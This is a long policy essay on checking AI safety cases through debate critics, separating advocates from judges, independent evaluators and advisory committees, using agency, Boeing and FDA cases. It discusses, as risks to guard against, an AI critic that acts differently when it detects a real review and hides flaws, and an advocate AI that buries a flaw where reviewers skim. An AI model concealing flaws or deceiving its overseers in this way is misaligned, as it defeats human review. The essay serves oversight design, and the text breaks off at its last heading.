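Debate training rewards the critic when the advocate loses, so a critic that let false answers pass would earn less reward over thousands of debates, and training would change its behaviour. But the critic may be able to tell a real review from a training debate. If it cares more about the safety case being approved than about the reward for winning, it could object honestly throughout training and keep quiet in the real review.

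In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Training with the weakened judge soon taught the solver to ignore its instructions, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual level. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge performed worse than it did with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call misalignment caused by a prompt a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a hidden aim during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

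Shared blind spots could do similar damage without bad intent. A critic trained on the same data and by the same methods as the advocate may make the same false assumption. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critics mostly erred by failing to reject wrong answers rather than by inventing objections, although this doesn't establish that the shared model was the cause.

A second AI objector helps only if it fails on different occasions from the first. Suppose an objector finds 90% of fatal flaws but has a 30% chance of concealing any flaw it finds, so that it reports only 63% of them. If the system had a 50% chance of being safe before the review and the recognition rate is 90%, a review with no successful objection raises that chance to 70%, compared with 84% for an objector that never conceals flaws. Adding an identical copy of the first objector would leave the figure at 70%. Adding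 a different model with the same rates of error and concealment, but whose failures are independent of the first's, would raise it to 82%. Models from rival companies are more likely to fail independently than two copies of one model, but they often learn from similar text, so their errors won't be fully independent.

Judges can use an objection from a system they don't trust, provided they can check it. But the system's silence is reassuring only if it was able and willing to object. Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that arguments relying on AI advisers work only if the developer has first shown that the advisers are trustworthy. Planting flaws would measure the system's ability to find them, but a system that recognised the planted flaws could report them and conceal a real one.

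### When both debaters are far stronger than the judge

The human experiments mainly provide evidence about *r*, the recognition rate, because researchers assigned one debater to the true answer and that debater never had to discover whether the other side was wrong. If judges are equally accurate whichever side is true, Carro and colleagues' results correspond to *d* = 1, *r* = 0.576 and *f* = 0.424. A judge's acceptance would then raise the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 57.6%, or to 65.3% with weighted voting. Acceptance by such a judge therefore leaves considerable doubt about a claim, even when the objector finds every flaw. None of these experiments tested expert reviewers.

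Elasky and colleagues' critics had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, so the results are also relevant to *d*. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems and correctly judged whether an answer was right 76–91% of the time. This gives some reason to expect AI objectors to find flaws in arguments they could not have written. But programming problems and puzzles have definite answers, and nobody had designed these solutions to hide a flaw.

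Kenton and colleagues show how far the two rates can differ. Their critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it on the correct answers, but improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, and most of the difficulty was in getting a weaker judge to agree.

None of these experiments used debaters far more capable than human experts. With such debaters, equal eloquence would not be enough, because a judge who found both sides irresistible might in effect toss a coin. Both *r* and *f* would then be 0.5, and by the earlier formula the judge would learn nothing even if the objector found every flaw. The truthful side needs an advantage that the judge can still perceive, such as a prediction that comes true or a test that a clerk could run.

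The limited evidence on larger gaps in ability suggests that debate works less well as the gap grows. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier Google DeepMind study in which debate could make a judge less accurate if the debaters were much stronger than the judge. Elasky and colleagues describe work by Engels and others (2025) that compared oversight methods in four games. At a fixed gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

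## Separating advocates from judges: agency hearings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Debate and cross-examination regulate what an advocate does in front of the judge. Advocates can also persuade in private, over lunch or in a long exchange of messages, where no objector can hear or answer them. American federal agencies are especially vulnerable to this because the same agency often employs both the advocate and the judge. To limit this, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 restricts who may talk to the people deciding a formal case.

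### Walls inside an agency

The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive practices, is a typical example. One of its lawyers argues the case against a company, an administrative law judge chosen by the commission hears the evidence, and the commissioners make the final decision.

Section 554(d) of the Act bars employees who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, or any factually related case, except by appearing openly as witnesses or lawyers. The official who hears the evidence may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* also bars that official from working under the supervision of investigators or prosecutors, so the official can rule against the advocate without displeasing their own boss. In the 1980 case *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, reproduced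 on the legal site OpenJurist, a federal appeals court held that the section covers anyone whose earlier work on a case has given them a "will to win", whatever their job title.

Section 557(d) bars people outside the agency from privately discussing the merits of a case with anyone involved in deciding it. An official who receives a forbidden message must place it on the public record, with a written summary of anything said aloud, according to the text from the Office of the Federal Register. The other side can then answer it. Under section 556, as reproduced on Justia, the agency may treat a party's knowing violation of this ban as sufficient reason to decide against that party. Section 556 also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order and requires the agency to base the order on evidence in the record.

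A dispute over television channels shows what the ban is for. In the 1950s the Federal Communications Commission moved a valuable channel from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. The head of a company that stood to gain had lobbied commissioners one by one, written them letters that never entered the public file, and sent them turkeys at Christmas. In 1959 a federal appeals court threw out the decision in *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States*. *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (1977), from ACUS, the federal body that advises on agency procedure, points out that the Act's rules on the record did not technically apply, because the Act did not require a formal hearing for this kind of decision. The judges thought private lobbying was unfair anyway, and Congress added section 557(d) in 1976. The ruling gave opponents a chance to answer the arguments,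 which is all a rule of this kind can guarantee, and the channel still ended up in St. Louis.

The rules are weaker before a case formally begins. A Commodity Futures Trading Commission decision describes how two of the agency's judges responded when accused companies objected that its enforcement staff had talked privately with the commissioners in 1996. Judge Levine ordered the staff to produce their written messages and list their conversations over about three months. Judge Painter refused to order this in related cases. He held that the ban on private contact covers only outsiders, and that the separation rules did not yet apply because there was no complaint.

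An AI company that copied the Act would have the same problem. Most conversations between a training team and senior leaders happen before anyone writes a safety case, and everyone involved is an insider. At OpenAI, one of the people who can veto a training run is a research lead or vice-president, who may well manage the team asking for approval. Stopping these people from talking to each other would be impractical, so the company would do better to give the decision to someone who does not direct the research.

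### Exceptions, and the cost of cutting judges off

Section 554(d) does not apply to the heads of an agency, so the commissioners who approve a complaint may later decide whether the accused company is guilty. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical licensing board had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and planned to hold its own hearing on suspending his licence. The justices ruled unanimously that investigating and judging the same case does not by itself deny a person a fair hearing. They presumed that officials are honest and required challengers to show a real risk of bias.

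The ruling set a constitutional minimum, so it is little evidence that the combination works well. The American Bar Association had called for legislation on separation in August 1970, after a study that *Agency Separation of Functions* says lasted more than 14 years.

A serious argument against stricter separation is that it could help a skilled advocate. Staff who have spent a year investigating a company often understand its technology better than anyone else in the agency. If they cannot advise the judge, the judge may depend even more on the documents that the company's experts wrote.

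Congress partly accepted this argument. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* exempts first-time licence applications from section 554(d), and Shulman's *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications* discusses the exemption at length. The usual justification is that a new licence raises technical questions about the future, whereas a prosecution accuses someone of past misconduct. A developer seeking approval for a new model would resemble a first-time applicant. If a law required a formal hearing, the regulator's own reviewers could therefore advise the judge, but the developer still could not contact the judge privately.

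A regulator could also keep advocates separate from the judge while leaving the judge access to most of its expertise. Section 554(d) excludes only staff who worked on the case or a related one, so the judge may consult other specialists. A regulator with two teams of AI experts could have one challenge the developer and the other advise the judge. This is expensive, and few public bodies have even one team.

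### How Boeing employees came to act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lacks the experts to check every part of an aircraft design itself, so it lets selected employees of the manufacturer check some parts on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

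Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, and they reported directly to the FAA. From 2009 Boeing chose its own representatives, and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 of these representatives. Their share of the work grew during the 737 MAX project. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

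The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

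### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had presented it as a modest addition to an existing system, for use in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and able to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. The officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know either.

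In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked FAA officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. That November, after seeing the expanded version of MCAS in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. In January 2017 he reminded the FAA to keep MCAS out of the manual. He had also written in an email about "jedi-mind tricking regulators" into accepting the training that the FAA had approved. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year.

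In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, that Boeing had strong financial reasons to keep training short. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The report also found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about a simulator test in which one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

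Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about such problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. FAA managers could also be too accommodating. They sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over whether debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable.

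Separating advocates from judges would probably not have prevented the crashes on its own. Boeing controlled the evidence, so even an independent engineer might have approved MCAS after seeing only the figure of 0.6 degrees. But the people best placed to notice that the figure was out of date were Boeing employees. The FAA relied on them to represent it in checking Boeing's work, even though Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

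Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve each new representative. It bans companies from interfering with these employees' work for the agency. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

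In February 2024, more than three years after the reform, an expert panel that the Act created reported that Boeing had reorganised its representatives in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation. The panel also found that managers could still retaliate against these people for checking the company's work, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions.

### Who appoints, pays and can remove an AI evaluator?

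Unlike Boeing's representatives, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside an AI company) have other employers and no power to approve anything. They can only investigate, advise and publish, and the company still controls much of what they need to do so.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed independence for evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only the power to redact confidential information, not approval rights over the full text of reports.

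The terms that emerged vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data or model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
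| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training records; pre-approved staff | Redactions; restrictions on using what employees say |

METR's terms are clearly the strongest of the four. They are described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which also reports that Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

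The companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. Some screening is reasonable, since evaluators will see secrets that rivals would pay for. But a company can also avoid evaluators who have embarrassed it before, and evaluators who hope to be invited back may soften their conclusions without being asked.

Evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access to models that it also uses in its research. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, is more worrying. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for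 the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs.

There is good evidence from another industry that these details matter. In Gujarat, India, factories traditionally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories, some of which were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked a sample of the auditors' readings. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors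 under the new rules reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but AI companies could adopt all the changes together.

Removal is harder to assess because the pilots are so new. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any additional access it requests, though Transluce may publish what OpenAI refused. Transluce can also complain to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so it will see anything redacted from the public version, which is a valuable protection.

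Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

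The October dismissals may discourage these conversations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes their voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its pilot as support for this pledge. A company can therefore apparently count a short, narrow assessment towards it.

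Illinois will require audits from 2028. A company cannot drop a legal duty when a launch is late, as it could a pledge, but the duty alone does not make an auditor independent. Large American companies had to have their accounts audited long before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The ban that evaluators proposed in their open letter would apply much the same principle to AI.

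By early December 2026 these arrangements had given outsiders access but no power to stop a model. METR had been inside Anthropic since October, and Transluce was due to begin six weeks at OpenAI. Apollo's pilot was already in dispute. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. The report is brief and second-hand, but it is consistent with the limits that Apollo and Transluce had already described.

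### A wall against a more persuasive advocate

Suppose an AI system argues for approval far better than any human could. Even without a skilled objector, a ban on private contact would stop the system from talking to each judge separately, noticing which arguments worked and adjusting its next message. The ban would also stop the developer's managers from applying pressure in private.

The written case can still persuade a judge who never speaks to the advocate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o had about 71% of the effect of a conversation with it. This is only a rough guide for expert reviewers, but it suggests that preventing conversation would remove only part of the advocate's influence. A safety case is also far longer than 200 words and could contain many more claims.

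Separation mainly protects the recognition rate. Suppose the judge initially gives the system a 0.5 chance of being safe, the objector finds 90% of fatal flaws, and ending private contact raises the recognition rate from 0.5 to 0.7. By the earlier formula, a review with no successful objection would raise the judge's confidence that the system is safe to 0.73 instead of 0.65. If the objector finds only 10% of fatal flaws, confidence would rise to 0.52 instead of 0.51.

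A judge who asks an AI assistant to explain the safety case may undo this protection. If the assistant is the model that wrote the case, the judge is again talking privately with the advocate, which can adapt its explanation to the judge's doubts without the objector seeing it. A different copy of the same model is not much better, because it may make the same mistakes or favor approval for the same reasons. In the Act's terms, the judge would be taking advice from someone who had worked on the case.

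Reviewers may find it hard to manage without AI help. When two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Nobody suggested these agents were trying to mislead the investigators. A more capable assistant might make fewer mistakes but be much harder to catch if it did mislead them.

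Section 557(d)'s treatment of forbidden contacts suggests a partial remedy. The judge could use an assistant from a different developer and put every exchange with it on the record, where the objector could read and answer it. This is easier than with human advisers because software can save the whole conversation automatically, so nobody has to summarize it from memory. The judge could also restrict the assistant to tasks that a clerk can check, such as finding every mention of a test or repeating a calculation.

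None of this would fully isolate a judge who works at the AI company. Someone who has used the company's model every day for months will have absorbed some of its explanations before the review begins, perhaps including explanations of its own behaviour. This is another reason to appoint at least one judge from outside the company.

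## Independent advisory committees: aducanumab and nuclear reactors

Few agencies or companies let outsiders make their decisions, but many ask outsiders for advice first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug, can ask a committee of independent experts for advice. *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*, a news article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA has 31 standing committees. For drugs, FDA can choose whether to consult them and whether to follow their advice.

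### How an FDA committee works

The committee on nervous-system drugs that met on 6 November 2020 is typical. FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2020) lists eleven voting members, seven of them from the standing committee. These seven were mostly professors of subjects such as neurology, psychiatry and statistics, but they included a senior nurse who represented consumers. FDA added four more for the day, including a second statistician and a retired pharmacist who represented patients. An executive from the drug company AbbVie represented the industry and had no vote.

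Members must report any financial interest that the decision could affect. FDA either excludes the member from the meeting or issues a waiver because it needs their expertise. This choice is awkward in a small field, because the people who understand a treatment best have often helped to test it. Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review* mentions that the committee for lecanemab, a later Alzheimer's drug, had only six voting members and that FDA issued two waivers. One went to a doctor who had run a trial site for the drug and who then dropped out of the review.

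The company normally writes a briefing document that argues for its drug, and FDA's reviewers write a separate one. At the meeting, both sides present their analyses and answer questions, and members of the public may speak. The committee then discusses the evidence and votes on FDA's questions. Members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can follow a respected colleague's lead, and then explain their votes in turn. The company is the advocate, FDA's reviewers are supposed to supply the objections, and the committee advises the FDA managers who act as judge.

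### The vote on aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of identical design, and stopped both in March 2019 after an independent monitoring committee found that they would probably fail. When Biogen then analysed further data, Study 302 appeared to show that the drug slowed mental decline, but Study 301 did not.

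FDA staff spent the next year working through the data with Biogen. They had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges with the company between July 2019 and July 2020, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. Nobody knows the full number, because FDA kept no complete record. One FDA reviewer said that Biogen took the notes at the working meetings and emailed them to the agency. The ban on private contact in formal agency hearings does not cover ordinary drug reviews. FDA encourages its staff to talk to companies, but also tells them to document what they discuss.

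FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness. From about October, after they had raised concerns, the statisticians received no more invitations to the group.

FDA and Biogen then wrote a single briefing document for the committee. FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and the cancer office first made sure that its own reviewers agreed. The neurology office skipped this step. It showed Biogen drafts of FDA's responses, and in October 2020 it asked the company to take a paragraph that FDA had written and move it into Biogen's part of the document. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

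At the meeting FDA's neurologists argued for the drug alongside Biogen. Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who had reviewed the trials, found "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study. Oakes (2020), in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, reported the votes:

| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
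| Does Study 302 provide strong evidence that the drug works, if one disregards Study 301? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all the studies, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Several members objected to the questions as well as the evidence. Michael Gold, the industry representative, said he could not see how to separate two trials with the same design. Scott Emerson, a statistician on the committee, called the proceedings "terrifically one-sided" and complained that Massie had not given his own presentation.

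Some specialists thought the committee was too harsh. In a comment on Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*, a co-director of a Boston centre for neurologic diseases wrote that members had too little time to examine why the two trials had produced different results. Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), who work for a clinical trials consultancy, argued in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* that the wide differences between FDA's clinical and statistical reviews had polarised the meeting and hindered a fair assessment.

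### How FDA approved the drug anyway

For nine months FDA considered aducanumab for ordinary approval, which requires substantial evidence that patients benefit. In April 2021 an internal council also gave unfavourable feedback, and within three weeks FDA switched to considering accelerated approval. For that, a company need only show an effect on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate here was the amount of amyloid in the brain. Sylva Collins, who ran FDA's Office of Biostatistics, opposed approval of any kind, as Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reported.

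FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021. *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021) is a memo to the committee's chair in which the head of FDA's neurology office acknowledged that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval. The members had agreed that the drug removed plaques, but Alzforum reports that they doubted whether this helped patients, because the link between plaque removal and slower decline was weak. FDA never asked them to vote on that link, which became the basis of its decision.

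FDA recommended approval for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, a broader group than Biogen had expected. The trials had covered only the early stages, and Biogen's staff worried that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility. Three committee members resigned in protest. FDA narrowed the label a month after its recommendation.

FDA's internal review, finished a week before the approval, found nothing improper in the staff's early contacts with Biogen, given how badly patients needed a treatment. But it found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that a joint briefing document was inappropriate when FDA's reviewers disagreed so much.

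### What the committee achieved

The vote probably influenced the kind of approval Biogen got, though it did not stop the approval. Dunn wrote that the conflicting trials and the committee's discussion of them had led FDA back to the accelerated route, which obliged Biogen to run another trial. The internal council's feedback in April also contributed to that decision.

FDA also had to explain itself in writing. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* describes an extensive effort by reviewers to answer the committee's criticisms, which is rare for the agency. Researchers quoted in Craven's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (2022) thought the rebuttal should be a model for when FDA rejects its advisers' view. At a later meeting on tofersen, a drug for motor neurone disease, FDA presented differing opinions from its own teams.

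The public discussion mattered most to hospitals and insurers, which had their own decisions to make. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug, and some insurers declined to pay for it. Biogen had expected Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover more than 85% of patients, but in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to people in approved studies. Biogen had forecast peak sales of up to $18 billion a year, but it sold $3 million worth in 2021. Hospitals and insurers might have reached the same conclusion from the trial results alone, but the committee had given them a detailed, independent assessment of those results.

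In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial that FDA had required, as a condition of approval, to confirm the drug's benefit (Biogen 2024). It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and that safety was not the reason. Lecanemab, which also targets amyloid, slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people and later won ordinary approval, so FDA may have been partly right about amyloid. But the committee had judged only whether Biogen's evidence for aducanumab was good enough.

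An AI company can more easily overrule its advisers if nobody else reads their advice. After FDA approved aducanumab, hospitals and insurers still had to decide whether to offer it or pay for it. A model that a company uses only internally faces no such second review, so the advice would have to reach a regulator or the public to have a similar effect.

### How often FDA follows the votes

Aducanumab was an exception, because FDA's decisions usually match its advisory committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare a vote with FDA's action for 298 of the meetings, and the two matched in 262 (88%). For new drugs, the share that matched depends on when one checks FDA's decision.

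| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had acted accordingly after one year | FDA had acted accordingly by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced.)

A year after the vote, FDA was about equally likely to have followed a favourable vote or an unfavourable one. The gap opened later, as FDA approved more drugs from both groups. The median delay before approval was 700 days after an unfavourable vote, against 74 days after a favourable one. Companies may well have produced better evidence during the longer delay. If so, many of these approvals did not really overrule the committee. But FDA seldom asked the advisers to look at the new evidence. It also approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before it had the results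 that its advisers had voted to wait for.

Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher quoted in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), takes the later figures as a sign that FDA was looking for reasons to approve drugs. She thinks this may be acceptable if patients want faster access and tolerate the risk, but alarming if it reflects the industry's influence.

The 88% doesn't measure how much the committees change FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or FDA may arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants. The wording of the aducanumab questions makes the last possibility plausible, although any such arrangement failed in that case.

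FDA has also been consulting its committees less often. It referred 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee first, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, puts the figure for 2021 at 6%. If an agency sends its advisers only the cases it finds difficult, they will miss flaws in cases that a persuasive advocate has made look easy. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings* (2025), the researcher Leah Rand said that the current administration had cancelled nearly all the committee meetings and convened ad hoc panels instead, some with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest.

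### Who speaks at the hearings

Rand and her colleagues studied the public part of 161 meetings held between 2015 and 2023. Of 1,481 testimonies, 82% supported approval and 11% opposed it, according to HealthDay (2025). Among patients who had taken the drug, and their relatives, support was 99%. Public health advocates who did not represent a particular disease were the only group that mostly opposed approval.

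Some 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and the true figure may be higher because the FDA does not require disclosure. For patients, the conflict was usually a travel grant from the company, since few can afford to fly to Maryland on a weekday. Each grant is innocent enough, but the grants give the company a say in which patients the committee hears from. Patients who stopped taking the drug because of side effects have less reason to come, and no one pays for their travel.

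A hearing about an AI system could be lopsided in the same way, with grateful users present and few people who could describe a harm. But testimony does not always decide the outcome. Several patients spoke movingly for aducanumab, and no committee member voted in its favour on the final question.

### A committee the regulator has to consult

American law requires an outside committee to advise the nuclear regulator on reactor safety. In June 1956 a group of outside scientists told the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that there was not yet enough information to be confident that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit two months later. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, into the Atomic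 Energy Act.

The Act requires the committee to review every application to build or run a commercial power reactor. Its report becomes part of the public record, except for classified material. The regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can disagree with the report, but it can't skip the review or hide unwelcome findings. The committee also has a permanent staff and can study a design over many meetings, whereas FDA's advisers had seven hours for aducanumab. More time should improve the detection rate, particularly for a flaw that no agency reviewer has already pointed out.

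In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He directed the commission to cut the advisory committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on matters that are truly novel or noteworthy. The committee kept its legal duties, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

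There is a reasonable case for this, since part-time experts add little by reviewing a familiar design again and delay has drawbacks. But somebody has to decide what counts as novel before the committee looks, and that person will often rely on the applicant's description, as the FAA did with MCAS. An AI advocate that wanted to hide a flaw would have good reason to put it in a section that looks routine.

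### Dismissing the advisers

A legal duty to consult a committee offers little protection if the judge can replace inconvenient members at will. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the government on who should receive which vaccines, and its recommendations partly determine what insurers must pay for. Kennedy, a longstanding critic of vaccines, said that conflicts of interest had damaged the committee and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. Two days later he named eight new members, several of whom had publicly criticised vaccines or vaccination policy.

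Conflicts of interest are a fair concern, as the waivers for FDA's committees show, but the usual remedy is to exclude a member from the decisions that the conflict affects. By removing everyone at once, Kennedy also removed members against whom he had made no specific case. The old committee's independence had depended on the restraint of successive health secretaries, and it ended when Kennedy chose not to exercise that restraint.

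This danger differs from that of a persuasive advocate, because the pressure comes from the person who receives the advice. In an AI company the two could combine. A chief executive convinced by the advocate may see sceptical advisers as obstructive and sincerely believe that new ones would be better. Replacing them would be harder if members had fixed, staggered terms and could not be dismissed without a stated cause, and if an outside body chose some of them.

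### Europe's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Under Article 90, the panel may on its own initiative send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, or that a model meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the market. FDA's committee had no comparable way to put the amyloid question on its own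 agenda.

The panel can issue an alert, but the Commission decides whether to act on it. The experts also have no right to inspect a model themselves. They can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but they must give a substantiated reason, which is hard to do when only that information would reveal the flaw. Alerts should therefore work best when some evidence of danger is already public, or when an employee or outside researcher brings it to the panel.

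### Eleven readers of one persuasive file

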